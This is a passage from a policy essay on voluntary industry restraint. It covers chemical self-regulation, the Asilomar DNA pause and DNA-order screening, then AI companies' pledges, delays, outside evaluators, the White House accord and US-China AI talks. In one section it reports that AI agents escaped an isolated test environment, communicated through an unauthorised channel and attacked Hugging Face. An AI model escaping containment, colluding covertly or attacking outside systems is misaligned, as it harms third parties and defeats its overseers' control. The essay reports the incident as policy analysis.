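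The association eventually accepted outside checks. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that a spokesman answered King and Lenox's findings by pointing to a new management system and a security programme with third-party verification. From 2005 every member had to have its management system certified by an outside auditor. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either. The auditors certified that a company had a proper management system, which it could have without reducing its pollution.

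### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists stopped some of their own experiments in 1974, before anyone had been harmed. They had just learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University had already postponed a plan to put genes from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in hamsters, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses. Other recombinant DNA work could continue, and nobody is known to have broken the pause.

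About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could go ahead with precautions that matched the risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits. The full pause had lasted about seven months, although many researchers waited longer for detailed rules.

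The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, issued those rules in June 1976. An institution that broke them could lose its NIH money. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, destroyed bacteria carrying an insulin gene because they had used a piece of DNA that NIH had not yet certified, then repeated the work. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with genetically altered cells without his university's permission, and NIH withdrew some of his grants. By then NIH was relaxing the rules because further research suggested that the dangers were smaller than Berg and his colleagues had feared.

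Few people stood to lose money from the pause. Most of the scientists worked at universities or public institutes and wanted to be first to publish a discovery. Because their rivals had stopped too, nobody fell behind by waiting. Commercial interest was only beginning. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and one of the inventors, Herbert Boyer, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976. The NIH rules did not bind companies that took no NIH money. In 1977 Congress considered extending the rules to everyone but passed no law, though the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, applied them to all laboratories within its limits.

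Asilomar is therefore a case of real restraint, but it was short and required fairly little sacrifice. It succeeded partly because the scientists proposed only to delay a few experiments until they had agreed on precautions, and never proposed giving up the technology.

### Companies that screen orders for DNA

The technique that Berg's group paused now supports an industry that sells DNA by post. A customer sends a genetic sequence as text, and the company makes the molecule. In 2002 researchers in New York showed the danger by building a working poliovirus from pieces they had ordered. Anyone can download the sequences of many viruses, so the companies that make the DNA are a natural place to check orders. Vermeer (2024) observes in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that effective controls on technology tend to focus on physical things because information is much harder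 to govern.

In 2009 suppliers of synthetic DNA disagreed about how thoroughly to check orders. Two large suppliers, DNA2.0 and GeneArt, proposed comparing orders automatically with a fixed list of dangerous sequences. A mostly German group of companies preferred to pay experts to examine suspicious orders, which would have cost more. After criticism, DNA2.0 and GeneArt joined three competitors in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and accepted expert review. The consortium's members screen both sequences and customers at their own expense. They say they account for about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. In 2010 the American government published voluntary guidance that largely matched their practices.

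Screening is more clearly a form of restraint than Responsible Care, because members spend money on it and turn away orders they could fill. A terrorist attack with purchased DNA would harm the whole industry, but a supplier that skips the checks saves money and can deliver sooner. Honest customers get no direct benefit from the checks, which add to the cost. As DNA has become cheaper, screening has become a larger share of its price.

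Researchers at MIT tested the screening system with the FBI's approval. They disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people, and ordered them from 38 suppliers. In 2024 they reported that 36 suppliers, including members of the consortium, had shipped the fragments. The researchers knew how to hide the sequences, so an ordinary criminal might have had less success. But a determined buyer needs only one supplier to miss the order, and the result shows that this can happen even at a company that screens in good faith.

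The White House tried to enforce screening through research funding, the method NIH had used after Asilomar. In April 2024 it told federal agencies to require the researchers they fund to buy only from suppliers that screen. Under such a rule, suppliers that refuse to screen lose customers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace the policy within 90 days, but they missed the deadline.

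### What made members comply

INPO and Responsible Care were both set up after notorious accidents, were funded by their members, and relied on meetings where executives could embarrass one another. But INPO sent experts to inspect plants, and a bad grade could raise the owner's insurance bill or bring in a regulator with the power to close the plant. Chemical companies in Responsible Care assessed themselves, and those that did badly faced few consequences.

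In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an essay for the Tuck School of Business, King finds that effective schemes rely on pressure from government or campaigners, impartial checks, and forums where members can revise the rules. Responsible Care had the forums from the start and added outside auditors in 2005, but the measured results did not improve. This suggests that auditors make little difference unless they examine what a company does and somebody acts on what they find. Asilomar needed fewer inspectors because most of the scientists depended on the same source of money.

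Who runs the scheme also matters. INPO does not lobby for nuclear power, while the Chemical Manufacturers Association was founded partly to protect companies from regulation. The oil spill commission warned oil companies not to put a safety body under the American Petroleum Institute, which had long opposed stricter rules. The industry nevertheless set up its Center for Offshore Safety under the institute in 2011.

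A voluntary scheme can do harm if a government accepts it in place of regulation. American electricity companies avoided federal rules on toxic coal ash by promising to follow a voluntary plan. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee broke and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The NRC now plans to inspect nuclear plants less often, and its chair, Ho Nieh, justifies this by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Yet INPO's warnings mattered at Peach Bottom because the regulator could close the plant.

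INPO faces this change just as new companies enter the business. Camacho reports that only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's supplier programme by April 2026. Others said it was too early to commit or that they might join later. Many of these companies have never built a reactor, so they have not seen the savings that persuaded older utilities. An accident at one of their plants would still hurt the whole industry.

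David Victor, a professor of public policy on INPO's advisory board, wants AI companies to copy INPO. In the Los Angeles Times in September 2026, he argued that Washington seems to have lost the ability to threaten them credibly with regulation. He also argued that the evaluators Anthropic's chief executive wants to place inside AI companies would lack INPO's independence. Copying INPO would also be harder for companies that compete more closely than utilities did. For most of INPO's history, utilities sold electricity in separate territories, so they could show a visiting engineer from another company almost everything. Oil companies feared that such a visitor would learn their trade secrets, much as governments have feared that arms inspectors would learn how to attack them.

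## What AI companies have given up so far

AI companies don't inspect one another as nuclear utilities do, but several have limited their own products or profits. In most cases, the company could have gone ahead without the limit and had a commercial reason to do so, so the cases differ mainly in how much the company gave up and whether it kept the limit once that became costly.

### Promises that companies later dropped

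In 2018 several thousand Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. That June Google said it would let its Maven contract lapse, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. Maven was reportedly worth only about $9 million at first, although leaked emails suggested it could grow to $250 million a year. In October Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles, but it also lacked some of the required certifications, so it might not have won.

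Google deleted the pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, after more than six years. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and another executive, James Manyika, explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Military customers were also becoming more attractive. That July the Pentagon awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI had removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024.

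OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also abandoned a limit on investors' profits. It began in 2015 as a non-profit organisation and set up a company in 2019 to raise money. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. In 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank led an investment of up to $40 billion, but up to $20 billion of it depended on OpenAI restructuring by the end of the year. That October OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares and gave the non-profit about 26 percent of the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had argued that the cap made sense when one company might dominate AI, but not when many were competing. OpenAI was still losing money, so the cap had not yet cost investors anything.

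Anthropic has revised its safety promises too. In 2023 it promised to define each level of danger in detail before it built models that reached the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude 4 Opus, its first model to need the third level of protection, without publishing all the detail it had promised about the fourth. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced that promise and that its policy did set thresholds for the fourth level. In February 2026 the company dropped a more important commitment, not to train a more capable model unless it had adequate safeguards ready. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping while its competitors went ahead. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might loosen its safety requirements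 if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

### Customers and contracts refused

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-controlled companies, even those operating outside China. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic was then earning about $5 billion a year, so a loss of $300 million would have been about 6 percent. Its growth replaced that amount within months. Anthropic also wanted to protect its product by keeping Chinese competitors from training their models on Claude's answers. In February 2026 it accused three of them of doing this through about 24,000 fake accounts.

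Anthropic had let the Pentagon use Claude, including on classified networks, but its terms forbade mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic agree by 27 February 2026 to allow every lawful use. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, which also threatened its business with defence contractors. The Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, but Anthropic told a court that the government's actions could cost it billions in revenue that year.

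Within hours, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon that it said contained similar limits. It later tightened the wording on surveillance after Altman conceded that the deal had looked opportunistic. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California blocked much of the government's action, though an appeals court in Washington left a related order in force. Anthropic also gained admirers from the dispute, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. But the company could not have counted on that when it refused, so this is the clearest case of an AI company making a large sacrifice to keep a limit. The Pentagon quickly found another supplier, which also suggests that one company can achieve little alone.

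### Models that companies delayed or weakened

Companies have also held back finished models, usually briefly. In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) recounts that Amodei, the company's chief executive, postponed the release while he was closing an investment that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. After almost a week of tests, the staff concluded the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

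In April 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking to go on general sale. It gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their own software, and offered them up to $100 million in free use. An outside review by the research group Epoch AI found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. On 9 June Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic thus gave up about two months of wider sales, though it might not have been able to serve every customer anyway, because Mythos was expensive to run.

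The Chinese company Moonshot accepted a weaker product. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent, still far above its predecessor's 33 percent. Moonshot then let anyone download the model, so somebody with the right data could train the missing skills back in. That makes this limit easier to undo than one on a model that stays on its maker's own computers.

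OpenAI slowed its AI training after losing control of its own AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. In July 2026 it disclosed that agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had joined the attack. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that in August the company paused training on its most capable models and moved resources to safety.

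OpenAI paused only part of its training. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. It put its largest planned run on hold but continued training and testing at a smaller scale. In early September it launched GPT-6 Astra. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI halted the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September because of its researchers' safety concerns. By mid-November it was selling a further version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

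OpenAI was also short of computing power. In September, while Altman was talking about slowing down, the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to keep capacity for existing ones (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A company in that position loses less by postponing a large training run, because it can use the chips to serve customers. The safety concerns may still be valid, but the shortage makes the pause weaker evidence that OpenAI would accept a large commercial loss.

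### The call of September 2026

By September many AI employees wanted a general slowdown. More than 1,000 had signed a petition in July asking for a way to slow the field, and the researcher Jacob Coxon had just left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), an essay calling on the whole industry to slow down. It gives two reasons. AI was starting to speed up its own development (recursive self-improvement), and a more capable version of the agent swarm that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months.

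He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

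Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Hassabis expressed support within days, and Altman said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Trump rejected a slowdown. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Altman seems to have seen it similarly, telling staff that OpenAI might slow down together with other laboratories but that some might refuse, according to Ghaffary and Metz in *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff*.

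Martin also points to investors, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above $1 trillion. OpenAI postponed its sale beyond 2026, citing safety. Anthropic went ahead on 19 November and raised $81 billion. OpenAI can still sell shares later, so it has given up time and certainty rather than the money.

### OpenAI's proposal for a shared limit

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way to carry out the second step. Developers would agree not to build models beyond a certain capability until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. To give them a common measure for the limit, he suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. If a model assigns probability p to the piece that comes next, its error is −log p. The average of these errors is the log-perplexity.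 A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

*OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) gives OpenAI's measurements on a sample of its own computer code. The last column converts them, assuming natural logarithms.

| | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
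| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range where OpenAI expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

OpenAI associates these seemingly small differences with large changes in what its models can do. Publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer idea of OpenAI's position, a drawback Pachocki accepted.

A company at the perplexity limit could still make its model more capable by letting it reason for longer, which does not lower perplexity. Navies made a similar move when they turned to cruisers after 1922. Pachocki acknowledges this problem and recommends using several measures together. Companies also train and test on different data, so their scores are not comparable. They would need a common test that nobody had trained on, and someone they all trusted to run it.

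The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Altman endorsed Pachocki's proposal, but that Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should start. No other developer had agreed to the proposal when he published it. OpenAI has therefore proposed a reciprocal limit but has not yet accepted one.

### Why competitors may not simply agree to slow down

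American law makes such an agreement risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat a bare promise to limit output much like price fixing. Executives can go to prison for the worst violations, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

Good intentions are a poor defence in antitrust cases. In the 1970s an American society of professional engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978 because antitrust law is based on the premise that competition is good, and competitors may not decide otherwise. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to delay pollution controls, and they settled by promising to stop. AI companies that agreed to hold back would be delaying a danger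 rather than a remedy, but they would still be agreeing not to compete to make a better product.

Companies can do a good deal without an antitrust exemption. Each may slow down alone, and they may usually share safety research or agree on how to test models, as long as they don't use their meetings to fix prices or release dates. They can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to a plan, or lobby together for a law that slows all of them. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption before it worked on safety. The two statements are compatible, because Altman's covers standards and outside checks, while the legal danger is in agreeing to a joint limit on speed.

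Smaller AI companies have reason to favor keeping antitrust law as it is. The Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. A waiver would meet part of his objection if it permitted only government-supervised agreements and let outsiders challenge them.

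### How much the outside evaluators can see

Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators led to a dispute over what they could publish. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Amodei had promised evaluators could publish key findings without editorial control. But both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control on 5 October, according to two people who knew about the talks. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic answered that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it removed confidential information but did not seek to approve whole reports.

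Ten days later Anthropic announced its terms. Six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can remove narrowly defined details from the employees' reports but cannot veto their findings, and METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a removal. Newer evaluators get less access, and those at the lowest of three access levels need permission to publish.

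The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the original commitment but concluded that employee-like access had not fully survived in practice. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit a leading AI laboratory at all. He points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks, which Anthropic uses as its comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners. A team inspecting a single nuclear plant has had about 20 members. Even so, METR soon published a finding that outsiders could not have learned from Anthropic's products. In November, it used internal data and interviews to estimate that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

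Anthropic chose its evaluators and could presumably end the arrangement, though expelling METR would embarrass it. The company gave up some secrecy, but nobody outside it can make it act on what METR finds.

### The White House accord

The American government had a chance to make such promises compulsory but chose not to. On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The two-page document commits companies that train and release frontier models to four layers of control:

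1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that somebody fixes the problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

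The accord contains no penalties and creates no new legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a line saying "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

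The accord required little that the leading companies weren't already doing. They tested their own models, and two weeks earlier Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit outside evaluators. It may have required more of Meta and xAI, which had made no comparable public promise. Nothing in it limits how fast or how far a company may advance its AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Like the chemical industry's Responsible Care program after 2005, the accord provides for outside auditors but sets no penalty for a company that ignores them.

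### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the start moved from November to January. The delay is at least six weeks, and the company will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

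Anthropic also introduced an experimental 14-day wait between training a new model and using it to help develop the next model's abilities. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* adds that the company moved more than 100 employees from improving its models to safety work and fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its own systems.

The delay is real restraint if Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to train in November. Outsiders can't see its original schedule, though its embedded evaluators might be able to. The sacrifice also looks smaller given how fast the company is moving. If it now makes twice as much progress in a year as before, a complete six-week stop would still leave it with 46/52 of that, or nearly 1.8 times the old rate. Anthropic has not stopped completely, because Amodei's idea of pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.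 Smaller experiments can continue to improve the recipe for the large run, as they did during OpenAI's pause.

Anthropic was also well placed to wait. In November, the independent tester Artificial Analysis had ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, ahead of OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra. A company with the best model on sale loses fewer customers by postponing the next one. Anthropic will lose more customers by keeping to the limit if a competitor releases a better model before Anthropic's next one is ready, and we don't yet know what the company would do then.

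The 14-day wait slows development only a little today but could slow it more later. If a new generation of models takes six months to develop, a 14-day wait lengthens that cycle by about 8 percent. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests for a future law would lengthen it by a third to a half. If AI eventually cut the cycle to one month, even 14 days would lengthen it by nearly half. The faster recursive self-improvement becomes, the more a fixed wait slows it, though the previous model can go on helping with research during the wait. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI thinks even the longer waits are too short. He argues that nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

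### The charge of self-interest

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Common Dreams (2026) reports that the essay appeared that night, so traders may have been reacting to something else, but investors clearly didn't expect restraint to ruin the company. Critics suspect that talk of danger helps sell AI. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto lists a marketing ploy ahead of the share sale as one reading of the September essay.

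Amodei relies partly on self-interest. He writes that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in those practices. If he is right, a company can profit from accepting a limit because it helps the company hire better people, and competitors copy the limit for the same reason. He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. The forgone sales to Chinese-owned companies and the Pentagon dispute support this better than the short delays do.

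A more serious accusation is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. In the simplest version, big companies want regulation because small ones can't afford to comply. Anthropic's framework of June 2026, however, would exempt small start-ups. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that it would bind only developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, worry about a different kind of capture. They argue that nobody can yet reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be, so a regulator that judges models one by one might give companies official approval while they continue dangerously.

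Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI agrees with much of Amodei's second essay but doubts that Anthropic will act on it. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft in October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophe was imminent. He says people at Anthropic call that draft a mistake. The company has also supported state transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. Amodei now says that a federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, and that getting his proposals passed will be one of his top priorities. Bullock proposes writing the strong bill the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

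## What the United States and China have agreed on AI

The last of Amodei's three steps was an agreement between democratic governments and authoritarian ones such as China's. By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI, to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents, and to have people, not AI, decide whether to use nuclear weapons. American officials also describe a wider understanding about military AI, but it does not appear in China's official account of the talks. Neither government has accepted any limit on how capable its AI may become.

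### Geneva and Lima

President Biden and Xi Jinping discussed the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in November 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line for AI, and they approved further talks. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but reached no agreement, so neither side gave anything up. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Beijing most wanted to discuss these controls because Washington had been restricting chip sales to China for about a year and a half. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

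Six months later, in Lima, the two presidents affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The official Chinese summary made the same point. This is still the most specific limit on AI that both governments have put in writing.

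The promise to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands required little of either country. The United States had already adopted a similar rule for its own forces in 2022, and neither leader had an obvious reason to hand the decision to a machine. The promise covers only that decision, though the Los Angeles Times describes it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. Either military may still use AI to detect an attack or recommend a response, even if a president then has only ten minutes to decide whether to act. Neither country can check what the other does, because satellite images can show missile silos but not how far an officer relies on software.

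### The road to the September agreement

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks but found it much less interested in regulating AI. That changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model's hacking ability alarmed officials in both governments, who discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

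The Beijing summit produced only a plan for further talks. The South China Morning Post (2026) reports that Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun described "constructive exchanges" on AI and confirmed that the governments would hold a formal dialogue. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) reports few major new deals of any kind from the visit. Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026) of the Council on Foreign Relations finds that both governments claimed to have achieved stability but meant different things by it.

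The first round of the AI dialogue took place in September, just before Xi's visit to Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) cites China's commerce ministry as saying that the dialogue was part of the regular trade consultations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. Because they also negotiate over tariffs, they could in principle exchange relief from chip controls for a promise on safety. But either government can delay the AI talks to win concessions on trade.

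Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments' written accounts of what he and Trump agreed on AI are almost identical. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh, just before the loan of two pandas to a zoo in Atlanta. The two sides would hold an AI dialogue about risks and benefits, meet again in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) is the American version. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its passage on AI, which contains the same three points but says "super intelligence" instead of AI, and "by November" instead of "in November". The White House added that both leaders had agreed to use the new term. China's foreign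 ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

The agreement does not define an AI incident or specify who must report one and how soon. Neither government has a way to find out if the other keeps quiet about an incident. The agreement also contains no guardrails, which Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add. China may have conceded slightly more, because it agreed to discuss AI risks without getting the US to lift the chip controls it had complained about at the Geneva talks.

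In November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of them, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could be useful because a shared limit on capability would need, among other things, a common test. The Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the governments had set the next round for 27 November. It is not clear whether they held it.

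### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. Also on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he did not explain what these would be or when negotiations would start.

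China's account is less specific. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control. The report does not mention military decisions or guardrails. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding Bessent described was not in any written statement released after the talks.

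Both accounts may be accurate. Xi could have accepted the point in conversation, and keeping AI under human control would presumably include weapons. But China could later deny having made a specific promise without contradicting its own report of the meeting. The United States and Japan argued for years about whether Japan had guaranteed foreign chipmakers a fifth of its market, even though they had a letter on the subject.

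Bessent also described the understanding in two ways. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under the second, weaker version, a general could approve a campaign and let AI choose every target. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have not explained which operations count as major, how much involvement is enough, or how anyone would monitor compliance.

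The weaker version would restrict neither side much, since armies don't usually start major operations without an order. A strict version would be a real sacrifice because armies want AI partly for its speed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military hopes to use AI to decide and act faster than its opponents. He also warned that if nobody defines which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure may come to depend on the machine's recommendations. They could then comply with the wording of the understanding by approving every recommendation.

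### How hotlines and incident agreements work

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or a notification, that reduces misunderstanding without limiting capability. The United States and the Soviet Union developed several after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their leaders could communicate.

In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline linking Washington and Moscow by teleprinter. American leaders used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. During the 1967 war, Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, and President Johnson sent planes towards it. Soviet commanders could see the planes but could not tell why he had sent them, so Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that they were not joining the war.

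American and Soviet warships used to follow each other closely, and sometimes collided. In the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement, the two governments agreed that their ships would keep clear of each other and would not aim guns or missiles at the other side's ships in mock attacks. Naval officers from both countries met every year to review complaints. The agreement did not limit how many ships either navy had or where they could sail. Captains gave up a way of intimidating their rivals, and a crew could see immediately whether the other ship was following the rules.

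In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up permanent risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow to exchange routine notices, such as warnings of missile tests. The centres also carried the inspection notices required by the INF Treaty, so a confidence-building measure helped a real limit to work. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' role to cyber incidents. Some of these notices have outlasted the treaties. Russia kept announcing its missile launches after it suspended New START in 2023.

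Measures like these can also make it easier for rivals to accept limits. In a stag hunt, several years of answered calls and honest notices could lead each side to trust the other enough to hold back, though they would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma.

Because the steps are voluntary, a government can abandon them when relations worsen. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement. A hotline also fails if one side doesn't answer, as happened in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

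The American and Chinese militaries have since resumed regular contact. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that officers met from 18 to 20 November to review the two countries' own rules for encounters at sea and in the air, which resemble the 1972 agreement. In September the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but they had not finished it by early December. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) mentions disagreement within the American government as a reason for the delay.

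### Why the AI talks belong with the hotlines

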